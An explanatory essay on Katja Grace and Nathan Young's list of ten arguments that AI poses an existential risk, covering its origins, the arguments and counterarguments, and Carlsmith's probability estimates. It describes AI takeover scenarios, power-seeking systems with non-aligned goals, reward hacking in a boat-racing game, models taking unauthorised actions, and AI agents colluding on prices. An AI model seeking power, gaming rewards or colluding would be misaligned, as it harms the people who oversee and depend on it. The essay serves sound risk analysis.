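# "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk" by Katja Grace and Nathan Young

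## What the list is and how it was made

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, is a short list of reasons to think that artificial intelligence could end humanity or take away its control over the future. Grace and Young published it on 13 August 2024 on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project about the future of AI, and posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day. They collected other people's arguments rather than adding their own, wrote each one out in a few steps, listed objections to it and asked readers what they thought.

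Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in comparing philanthropic causes through structured argument and repeated discussion. In the spring of 2024, AI Impacts was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been alarmed about advanced AI. Grace's website says she researches technological trajectories and expert prediction, among other things. *Time* magazine has listed her among the hundred most influential people in AI. Young wrote for the blog as a guest, and his full profile there is "Forecasting, short stories, groups of 3, irony".

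### Terms

AI Impacts also runs a wiki, and the post is a copy of one of its pages, *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. The post uses the wiki's definition of an existential risk (x-risk), which is a risk that humankind goes extinct or that human influence over the long-run future shrinks drastically. Philosophers often use a wider definition, which covers any risk of the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent loss of its chance of a good future. The definitions differ on a future in which AI systems run everything and run it well. The wiki's definition covers that future because humans would have lost their influence, but the wider one may not. The list's two arguments about loss of control address this difference by adding a step from "humans lose control" to "the future is bad".

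A few more terms recur throughout. An agent is a system that pursues goals autonomously, and it is non-aligned if those goals are not compatible with human welfare and human values. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, the longest of the wiki's pages on single arguments, defines two others. Superhuman AI means AI at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and much better at some. A system is goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. This definition is deliberately broad. It includes humans because, although their preferences are often inconsistent, on the whole they bring about certain outcomes across a range of situations.

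### The ten arguments

In the order of the post, the arguments are these:

1. Competent non-aligned agents: people will build highly capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and those systems will get their way.
2. Second species: humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so an AI "species" with abilities superior to theirs would dominate humans.
3. Loss of control via inferiority: AI systems will make decisions so much better than people do that people will hand over most decisions, and the future with them.
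4. Loss of control via speed: AI will make events move too fast for people to steer.
5. Human non-alignment: AI may let some people build the future they would choose, and most other people might find that future catastrophic.
6. Catastrophic tools: AI will hasten the invention of other dangerous technologies and put them within reach of more people.
7. Powerful black boxes: developers do not understand the inner workings of AI systems, and a powerful system that nobody understands may do great harm.
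8. Multi-agent dynamics: AI will intensify the sort of competition that leaves all the competitors worse off.
9. Large impacts: AI will change the world a great deal, and great changes tend to bring great risks.
10. Expert opinion: the people best placed to judge the danger often give it a substantial probability.

The ten arguments are of several kinds. The argument from catastrophic tools is causal, because it gives the steps that would lead to a disaster. The argument from large impacts is heuristic, meaning that it applies a general rule to AI without specifying a particular disaster. The second species argument is an analogy, and the argument from expert opinion is a reason to believe a conclusion on experts' word.

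The entries follow much the same form. Each opens with a picture, often of an older case that resembles the AI one, such as the coronation of the child king Henry VI for the argument about inferiority. Two to four short statements follow, premises first. In some entries the last statement is the conclusion, while in others, such as the one on large impacts, readers have to draw it themselves. Below the statements, Grace and Young list one to three "selected counterarguments" (twenty across all the entries), then the names of people who have discussed the argument favourably, a link to a longer wiki page and a poll. The entries on powerful black boxes and expert opinion list no names, and the one on expert opinion also lacks a longer page.

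Grace and Young do not grade the arguments in the list. If an entry has only one thin objection, the argument may be strong or they may have missed better objections, and the format doesn't help readers tell which.

### Which came first

A rough version of the wiki page existed two months before the blog post, which Grace and Young introduce as a snapshot of the new page. On the wiki, AI Impacts lists Grace as primary author and Young and Josh Hart as other authors, but Hart is not in the post's byline.

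The post's copy of the list differs from the wiki original. The post gives the experts' typical estimate as 0.4% to 5%, while the wiki gives only 5%. The wiki lists sympathisers under "People who probably endorse this argument", a stronger claim than the post's "have favorably discussed". Grace and Young send readers to the wiki for an up-to-date version, but the post is worded more carefully on these points. They seem to have edited the copy without making the same changes to the wiki.

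### Forerunners

The work of separating the arguments began with Richard Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). After a conference on AI in 2019, Ngo reported surprise at how much the other attendees' reasons for concern varied. Ngo had thought of them as facets of one idea, but now counted at least six arguments. From most specific to most general, these were that a superintelligent system maximising the wrong quantity would seize control, that it is difficult to give a system the goals one intends, that AI systems that merely match human abilities could take over the world economically, that giving any human absolute power is dangerous, that people could misuse AI, and that anything with an impact as large as AI's deserves attention.

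Several arguments on the list clearly descend from these. "Large impacts" kept its name, as AI Impacts acknowledges in *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021). Ngo had included a strong version of that argument, in which AI would make humans only the second most intelligent species on the planet. By September 2021 AI Impacts was treating this version as a separate argument, so one of Ngo's six became two of the ten. Other connections are looser. Ngo worried about absolute power because it corrupts people and because anyone's values would drift over very long periods, while the entry on human non-alignment requires only that people want different things.

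Ngo also noted that having more arguments for a conclusion, as in any list of this sort, normally makes it more likely to be true. But if the members of a field keep their conclusion while their reasons for it change, that is a weak sign of motivated reasoning. Ngo offered nuclear weapons as a counterexample. Before anyone had built one, a worried person could have cited deliberate use, accidental use, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability, and the overall worry would have been reasonable even though the reasons varied.

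The other forerunner is Grace's (2022) essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published on 31 August 2022. The basic case has three steps: if people build superhuman AI, any given system will probably be goal-directed; the outcomes such systems aim for will probably be about as bad, for humans, as an empty universe; and if most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. Most of the essay is about gaps in this case. For several of them, Grace describes what the world might look like if the gap mattered, for instance an economy full of AI systems that act as if they were trying to make a company profitable but never try to take over anything. Grace did not present the gaps as refutations, since someone may well have already written down an answer to any of them, and described the essay as a step towards pages about arguments for AI risk and their counterarguments.

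Those pages did follow, though the essay contributed mostly to one of them. The wiki's page on competent non-aligned agents is built on the essay's three steps, slightly reworded. An earlier version of that page, *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, had weakened the first step by September 2023. It claimed that at least some superhuman systems, rather than any given one, would probably be goal-directed. AI Impacts later replaced "malign" with "non-aligned", which suits the argument better, since a system can have goals that are terrible for humans without wishing them harm. Meanwhile AI Impacts kept sorting the arguments, and in February 2023 it already had the argument from speed as a separate item.

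### From eleven arguments to ten

A draft from 18 June 2024, two months before publication, also had the title of AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*. It had eleven arguments and a note at the top that it left out evidence from opinion.

| Draft, 18 June 2024 | Post, 13 August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Competent malign agents | Competent non-aligned agents |
| Second species | Second species |
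| Loss of control via inferiority | Loss of control via inferiority |
| Loss of control via speed | Loss of control via speed |
| Vulnerable world triggered by AI | Catastrophic tools |
| AI empowers lone actors | Catastrophic tools |
| Catastrophic accidents | Catastrophic tools |
| Normal people's utopias | Human non-alignment |
| Destructive multi-agent dynamics | Multi-agent dynamics |
| Large impacts | Large impacts |
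| Powerful systems we don't understand | Powerful black boxes |
| (no entry) | Expert opinion |

The drop from eleven to ten thus hides two changes: the authors folded three arguments into one, and they reversed their decision about opinion.

The three arguments they merged all say that AI makes destructive technology easier to come by, but they differ in who does the damage. The "vulnerable world" argument concerns technologies that would let a small group cause enormous destruction while giving everyone else no matching defence. The argument about lone actors is that large projects have always needed many people's labour, which holds back projects that most people would refuse to join, and that AI labour would remove this obstacle. The third argument concerns accidents, which require no ill intent. The longer page, AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, lists all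 three as versions of one argument, alongside a fourth about AI bringing dangerous inventions forward in time.

In June, Grace and Young objected that the lone-actor argument identifies an effect but gives no idea of how strong it is. This is a serious objection, because the premises fit both a tiny increase in the chance of catastrophe and a huge one. The objection was lost in the merger and does not appear in the post, though it is still on the longer page.

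The authors handled a similar objection to the black-box argument better. The June version claimed only that systems nobody understands are more likely to misbehave, and they noted that this leaves the size of the harm open. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) adds a step linking the power of such systems to the scale of the harm, and keeps the objection beside it.

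### What counts as a separate argument

Grace and Young warn in the post's first footnote that the ten arguments are meant as different lines of reasoning but often do not point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Some describe the same causal path to the same catastrophe using different concepts. Grace and Young add that "line of reasoning" is vague, so people with different background assumptions may reasonably count differently. Ngo used a stricter standard, calling arguments distinct if a person could believe any one of them without believing any of the others, though he admitted a good deal of overlap in practice.

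A made-up example shows why the footnote matters. Suppose the ten arguments described ten independent disasters, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If all ten arguments described the same disaster, the chance would still be 5%. A reader can therefore learn almost nothing about the size of the risk by counting the arguments.

The arguments overlap considerably. AI Impacts' *Is AI an existential risk to humanity?*, an overview that Grace last changed on 15 July 2024, groups the arguments by scenario. It places the first four entries of the August list (the argument about agents, the second species argument and the two arguments about loss of control) under a single scenario, in which malign AI agents control the future. Even these four are not fully distinct. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through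 speed* notes that one version of the speed argument is really a form of the argument from inferiority.

The overview also gives Grace and Young's general verdict, which is that the balance of evidence suggests AI poses a substantial existential risk, though they know of no conclusive argument. They say the probability of the AI-agents scenario depends heavily on the reader's prior, meaning how likely the reader already thought it was that some arbitrary danger could destroy the world. Someone who starts from the rarity of human extinction and notices that none of the reasoning is rigorous can reach a much lower number from the same material. The verdict also deserves some caution because the page carries a warning that it may be "incoherent or inaccurate".

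### Upkeep

The wiki has hardly changed since. Grace last edited seven of the nine longer argument pages on 9 August 2024, four days before the post came out. Of the other two, Young last edited the page on large impacts on 13 August, and Grace reworded a parenthesis on the page about competent non-aligned agents on 26 September. Young restored the list to its 13 August version on 15 August, and it was still unchanged in May 2026. At that point, the AI Impacts change log showed only one edit after December 2024, a clarification to a page about a survey.

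Eight of the nine argument pages are marked as incomplete. The exception, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, is no fuller than the others. In places, the longer pages are less up to date than the summaries they are supposed to support. For example, the post attributes human dominance over animals to cognitive and coordination abilities, but AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* still has the June wording, which mentions only cognitive abilities. An example about AI agents competing to do tasks cheaply breaks off mid-sentence in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics*.

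## Four arguments that AI systems would come to control the future

In the first four arguments on the list, AI systems rather than people end up deciding how the future goes. The argument from competent non-aligned agents is based on the systems' goals, and the second species argument is based on a comparison with animals. In the two arguments about loss of control, people either hand their decisions to AI systems or cannot make them fast enough.

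### Competent non-aligned agents

AI Impacts assumes that people will at some point build superhuman AI, and that nobody will make any further special effort to reduce the risk from it. The second assumption is hypothetical. To decide whether such an effort is worthwhile, people need to know what would happen without it.

The first step is that at least some superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed. Systems that pursue goals are useful, so companies will want to build them, even some that look dangerous. Training can also produce them by accident, because pursuing a goal is often a good way to do a complicated task. A system with conflicting preferences will sometimes work against its own goals, which may push a slightly goal-directed system to pursue goals more consistently.

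Not everyone accepts that useful AI needs goals. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophers' review of the debate, cites Eric Drexler's view that people can build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense, and that doing so would be wise. Another objection is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Horses want things and act to get them, but they don't direct everything they do towards a single goal, and a horse that did would probably be less valuable to its owner. Perhaps the market will also favour AI systems that don't pursue a single goal in everything they do. AI Impacts concedes that people might still be able to build systems that do.

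The second step is that the outcomes such systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. Nobody has a full description of what any person wants, let alone a way to put it into a machine. Goals that are useful but would lead to terrible outcomes are much easier to find. For example, a company might profit for years from a powerful system whose only goal was to raise the company's revenue, and which obeyed the law only when breaking it would reduce that revenue. A system whose goals differ from human ones will probably also have reasons to gather knowledge, resources and power, since these help with almost any goal (instrumental convergence), and this brings it into conflict with people.

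Developers also have no reliable way of giving a system the goal they intend. Bales and colleagues describe two cases from reinforcement learning, where developers train a system by rewarding its behaviour. One system, rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another learned to collect shields as protection against monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Even if developers had full control over each system, different people would choose different goals, and the systems that spread most widely might not be the safe ones.

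One objection to this step is that people's values already vary a good deal, and training might bring a system's values within the human range even if the match was imperfect. Another comes from a reader on the forum LessWrong, who found the argument less compelling now that language models learn so much about human motives from human writing. However, a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of an AI programmed to lose at chess. It would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even after learning what people mean by "good".

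Evidence from real systems bears mainly on this second step. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the AI company OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents in which its models failed to follow instructions or did things nobody had authorised. These incidents support the claim that developers cannot reliably control what their systems try to do, but an unauthorised action is very different from a lasting goal as bad as extinction.

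The third step is that if most superhuman systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. The argument has a gap here because its first step is only about "some" systems, a weaker claim than in Grace's 2022 essay. That step leaves open whether the goal-directed systems would outnumber or outcompete the others.

AI Impacts describes two ways in which systems with bad goals could get what they want. A system might quickly destroy humanity, which would otherwise stand in its way, using technology it had designed or abilities it had gained by improving itself. Or AI systems might gradually accumulate wealth and power, since greater intelligence makes both easier to acquire.

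Both arguments depend on AI systems having a large advantage over people, and there are reasons to doubt it would be large enough. AI systems would be competing with people who have the latest technology, including other AI systems. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a competent human at noughts and crosses, and a machine could not make forks twice as good as today's, because most of a fork's value comes from having a handle with prongs on the end. Nobody knows how much room there is in the tasks that matter for power, such as strategy or weapons design. Intelligence is also only one advantage among many. People start with nearly all the money, land and legal authority, and the argument is incomplete without a reason to think intelligence would eventually outweigh these.

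### The objection from corporations

The same steps seem to apply to corporations, which pursue profit rather than human welfare and are more capable than any individual. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity, so anyone who accepts the argument about AI has to explain why AI is different.

In the comments on AI Impacts' post, one reader denied that there was much to explain, because some corporations could pose an existential risk if nobody kept them in check. The examples included Exxon's suppression of its own climate research, the companies that ignored the dangers of leaded petrol, and the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Another reader asked what keeps corporations in check and whether it would work on AI. The first replied that governments already struggle to tax multinationals, which can afford teams of accountants to look for loopholes. The reader added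 that an organisation with artificial general intelligence could put far more thought into the search.

A better answer, from Carlsmith, is that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. A company run entirely by AI systems would have neither restraint. This explains why humanity has survived corporations so far, and implies that they could become more dangerous as AI systems replace their staff.

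### Putting numbers on the premises

AI Impacts finds the argument "suggestive but not watertight". Its overview of the arguments gives an "apparent status" for the other three but not for this one, though it describes the general scenario of AI agents controlling the future as "plausible but not guaranteed". One of the listed objections is that the outcome depends on how many systems have bad goals, how bad those goals are, and how much more capable the systems are than their rivals.

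In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith divides a similar argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that makes plans, understands what power would bring it, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power | 65% | 65% |
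| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
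| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. If the first premise were certain, which is close to the wiki's assumption that people will build superhuman AI, the product would be 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 7.9%. This estimate is higher by about half, but it is still below 10% because the other premises are uncertain.

The wiki's argument also leaves out any special effort to notice and correct early failures. This would raise the number further, because Carlsmith's figures allow for the chance that people make such corrections.

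Small disagreements about the probability of each premise can change the result a lot. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The method can also underestimate the risk. People hesitate to assign very high probabilities, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the answer, and a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

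### The second species argument

According to the second species argument, humans dominate other animals mainly because they have better cognitive and coordination abilities. If another "species" with better abilities than humans appeared, it would dominate humans in the same way, and AI will in effect be such a species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The argument doesn't rely on an account of what AI systems want.

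If intelligence brought dominance, we would expect other intelligent species to dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated beetles. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. A defender could reply that intelligence brings dominance only above some threshold, which humans alone have crossed. But humans would then be the only example, and we can't infer from one example whether a further increase in intelligence would bring another leap in power.

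Human dominance may also come less from individual intelligence than from culture, the knowledge that people store and pass on. An uneducated person alone in the wild would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This objection weakens the analogy but is not very reassuring, because AI systems learn from human writing and can share information with one another more easily than people can. However, people would still have that knowledge too, and chimpanzees never had anything comparable.

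Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can choose how they build and use AI. How much this helps depends on how well developers can control a system's goals, which is the central question in the argument about agents.

AI Impacts also objects that differences in capability need not lead to extinction. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries have eventually gained independence. Survival alone would not answer the argument, because the wiki counts a lasting loss of human influence as an existential risk. Independence is more relevant, because it shows that a loss of control can be temporary. Under "apparent status", AI Impacts calls the argument "somewhat suggestive" but says it does not appear to be valid, meaning that its conclusion does not follow from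 its premises. It adds that somebody might be able to construct a valid version.

### Loss of control via inferiority

In this argument, if AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions to them. Humans will then lose control of the future, and the future will probably be bad for them. The post illustrates this with a picture of Henry VI, a child king. Others governed in his name without having to overthrow him. AI Impacts notes that the AI systems' advantage could be lower cost or greater speed as well as better thinking. The longer page also includes a step in which AI systems manipulate situations to make decisions that nobody gave them, but the argument works without it.

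AI systems could therefore come to control the future without being hostile. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue this in more detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They say economies and governments serve people tolerably well at present partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and officials and police officers can refuse orders. If AI systems do this work instead, institutions will have less reason to provide what people want, just as governments funded by oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens.

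Each AI system could do exactly what its user asked while society as a whole drifted away from human interests. Losses of human influence would also reinforce one another. A government might tax AI companies and use the money to support everyone else, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. People might stay rich but have little say or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI systems can put the same resources to more profitable use.

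Unlike the wiki's short version, this account gives a reason to expect a future outside human control to be bad. In its overview, AI Impacts says only that losing control is "a very bad sign" on the face of it.

The main counterargument is that people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it has not disempowered them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that earlier software took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person decides what to calculate and what to do with the answer. AI systems can increasingly make those decisions too.

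AI Impacts adds that companies are more competent than any individual but don't overpower people, because they have to compete for customers. AI systems might have to compete for users in the same way, and users could keep track of which ones deserved their trust. This reply works as long as people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Trustworthiness may also be hard to judge. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom AI Impacts quotes, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot easily tell an honest candidate from one who is merely good at interviews. Unlike the child, people might never become as competent as the AI systems they had chosen.

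Another objection, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that stories of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps improving without interruption while humans lose influence. If the upheaval also disrupted the companies and governments that pay for AI, progress might stall before people had lost much influence. AI Impacts' verdict on the argument is "suggestive, but as stated does not appear to be valid", because of the software objection.

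### Loss of control via speed

The argument from speed has four steps. First, AI may produce very rapid changes in technology and society. Second, faster change leaves people less able to control events, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response. Third, events could move so fast that human choice hardly matters. Fourth, if people are not continually involved in choosing the future, it is likely to be bad by their standards. AI Impacts illustrates the argument with stopping distances, since even a driver with perfect brakes will crash if there is no time to react.

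"Speed" can mean four things here. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier generations produced comparable technologies, AI may speed up the invention of other technologies, such as weapons, and new technology may change society faster than it used to.

In 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. It may not carry over to messier work.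 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. These findings support the first step of the argument for one company's AI research, but they do not show that society is changing at twice its old pace.

The strongest counterargument is that AI also speeds up human responses. It can help people detect dangers, weigh options and take part in decisions. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers some support for this by estimating how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Progress in AI comes from better methods and more computing power. If better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be arriving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding them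 takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods, or between four and nine times. Cotra estimates about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

People with AI can evidently do some things much faster. But the people in this example are causing the change, and the calculation gives no reason to think that regulators, courts or voters have sped up as much. Carlsmith points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to cut back on nuclear power, and that similar reactions to early AI failures could prevent a catastrophe. If AI improves very quickly, such reactions have less time to take effect.

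AI Impacts also suggests that deliberate steering may not have contributed much to civilisation's survival so far, in which case losing it would matter less. It further objects that the argument seems to justify worry about many fast-moving technologies, although it allows in its overview that this worry may be correct. There it calls the argument "heuristically suggestive", subject to the high burden of proof that so unlikely an event arguably demands.

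The assessment of Anthropic also suggests how slowly people can notice a change. At double the old pace, the company would have made 22 weeks' worth of progress during the 11-week investigation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. METR published that view in November, nearly four months later.

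## Five arguments from human use, competition and general rules

Three more of the arguments would apply even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because in them people cause the catastrophe through what they want, the tools they invent or the way they compete. The other two, from black boxes and large impacts, are heuristics and don't describe a particular disaster.

### Human non-alignment

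People with very different ideals can agree on most of what to do today. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. AI may give some people or groups that much power, and most other people might find the result catastrophic.

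The blogger Scott Alexander and Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, give similar explanations for why the agreement would break down. Moral systems agree about familiar cases, such as the wrongness of stealing from the poor, but they need not agree about cases far outside that range. Similarly, two curves through the same few points can be close together near those points and far apart elsewhere. Carlsmith's example is two kinds of utilitarian who think alike and even belong to the same blogging communities. With unlimited power, those who want as much happiness as possible would fill the universe with bliss, while those who want as little suffering as possible would empty it.

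Grace adds that people can come into conflict even if their goals are compatible in principle. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, red cubes would satisfy both. But if there isn't enough energy for both projects, each person has a reason to take the other's share.

All these examples involve people who want to use everything there is. Most people want less than that, and a much richer world might satisfy many of their ideals at once. Sharing would still fail if people objected to what others did with their share, or if one group was so powerful that it didn't need to share. The argument is therefore most worrying if AI concentrates power in a small group.

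One objection is that the argument applies to anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. As the argument is written, the objection is correct. Literacy and economic growth also help people to bring about the futures they want, but they spread power widely and increase it gradually, so people still have to bargain with one another. To answer the objection, the argument needs the further premise that AI would increase some people's power unusually quickly and unequally. AI Impacts concedes that the problem isn't specific to AI, but says that AI may force people to face it before they have the tools to deal with it. In any case, the objection only concerns how AI compares with other technologies, and AI is no less dangerous if other things carry the same danger.

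AI Impacts also objects that people might largely agree about which outcomes are good after enough reflection. Nobody knows whether they would, and a person who gained great power could use that power without reflecting first.

The argument also doesn't quite fit the wiki's definition of an existential risk. The utilitarian's future fits because no humans are left in it. In the Christian's future, humans survive and some of them are firmly in charge. Most people might hate that future, but human influence would not have shrunk, since it would only have passed to fewer people.

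### Catastrophic tools

AI could also help people invent or use other dangerous technologies. AI Impacts illustrates this with a nuclear test, and notes that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. A surge of intelligent effort might produce several such ideas quickly. The entry combines four versions of the argument, about faster discovery, a "vulnerable world", unpopular projects and accidents.

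In the version about faster discovery, AI brings forward technologies that people already fear, such as engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology, and probably others that nobody has thought of. AI Impacts says these risks are more threatening if they arrive sooner, but also notes that AI should speed up defences too. If AI sped up everything equally, defences would be just as advanced when each danger arrived as they would have been without AI. So the argument works only if some part of defence, such as passing laws, testing vaccines on people or replacing old equipment, speeds up less than the dangers do.

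A recent case from cryptography supports both the argument and the reply. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards the government wants everyone to adopt.

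Defenders have a head start because the companies went looking for weaknesses, but replacing cryptography is slow. The companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now. They have brought this forward, but still expect it to take until the first half of 2027. The head start only helps organisations that finish before someone hostile makes the same discovery, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had also argued for acting quickly. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they predicted that cyberattacks would grow in number and complexity, but said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses.

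The vulnerable-world version is about technologies against which there is no good defense. Its other premise is that some people want to destroy humanity, or would risk doing so to get something else. Grace and Young object that developing a catastrophic technology doesn't make its use highly likely. Nine states have nuclear weapons and nobody has used one in war since 1945, which supports their objection. But the risk depends heavily on how many people have access. If each group with a certain weapon had an independent 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would use it that year would be about 0.9% with nine groups (1 − 0.999⁹) and about 63% with a thousand.

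There is some evidence that AI is widening access. In the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also describe growing evidence that attackers use AI in real cyberattacks. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons (AsiaOne, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

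These findings go beyond what was known when Grace and Young made their list. Grace and Young name Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, among those who had discussed the argument favourably. But the 2024 passage that AI Impacts quotes says there was no strong evidence that AI systems of the time posed this risk, only that future threats were hard to rule out. By 2025 companies could not rule out the risk from systems they were about to release, though this is still weaker than evidence that a novice with AI could succeed.

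Large crimes such as genocide have needed many helpers, and in the version about unpopular projects, AI does their work. This assumes that AI systems would refuse less often than people do. Developers use safeguards to try to make them refuse, so the strength of this version depends on how well those safeguards work and whether criminals can get systems without them.

In the version about accidents, AI leads to many more very powerful technologies, so there are more opportunities for something to go badly wrong.

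None of the versions shows that such a technology could end humanity. Grace and Young note that technologies this destructive may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI. Killing everyone is also much harder than killing very many people, because survivors in remote places could rebuild. The argument therefore supports a risk of mass death better than a risk of extinction.

### Multi-agent dynamics

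Competition can leave all the competitors worse off, and AI may intensify it. One cause is selection pressure, in which the behaviour that survives best spreads even if nobody likes the result. AI Impacts gives the example of a company that would like to use a safer but more expensive pesticide, but might then lose business to a competitor that used the cheap one, leaving nobody better off. With AI, companies could search for pesticides that work better, but also for ones whose harms are harder to trace.

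Slack in a market protects people from this pressure. Shoppers don't compare every price, so a company can afford to treat its workers better than it has to. If AI tools compared every price, a company might need to offer the lowest one to survive, and many workers could be worse off so that shoppers could save a little.

The other way is through high-stakes races. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, both want the technology to be safe, and each can either be careful or race ahead. In this made-up example, the first number shows how good each outcome is for A and the second how good it is for B, including the danger to both.

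| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and likewise for B. So both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

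The result depends on the numbers. If a penalty took 1.5 from anyone who raced, being careful would be better whatever the other developer did. If racing alone were so dangerous that it was worth only 2.5 instead of 4, each developer would prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to be careful too. They would then need a way to check on each other, but no penalty. To apply the argument to real developers, we would need to know which of these games they are playing.

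AI could ease such conflicts as well as worsen them. AI Impacts suggests developers might race less if they knew more about who was ahead, since racing makes most sense when the winner is uncertain. However, two developers who learned they were evenly matched might race harder. AI Impacts also says that using AI agents to respond to nuclear attacks could change the balance between nuclear powers in either direction. So the second premise, that AI will intensify the relevant competitions, is in doubt, and Grace and Young offer no evidence for it in the entry.

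*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons to believe it. AI agents that act autonomously and adapt have an advantage over systems that wait for a human, so competition encourages people to use them. As more people do, the agents will interact more with one another. But developers mostly test their systems in isolation, and errors acceptable in one system could compound across a network.

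Hammond and colleagues also describe a wider range of failures than the list does. Agents with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict), as in the race above. Agents with the same goal can also fail to cooperate (miscoordination), and agents can cooperate when people would rather they competed (collusion). For example, AI systems that set prices for rival shops might keep all the prices high. Collusion complicates the hope that AI will help everyone cooperate, because a group of agents could use the same skill to benefit themselves and harm everyone else.

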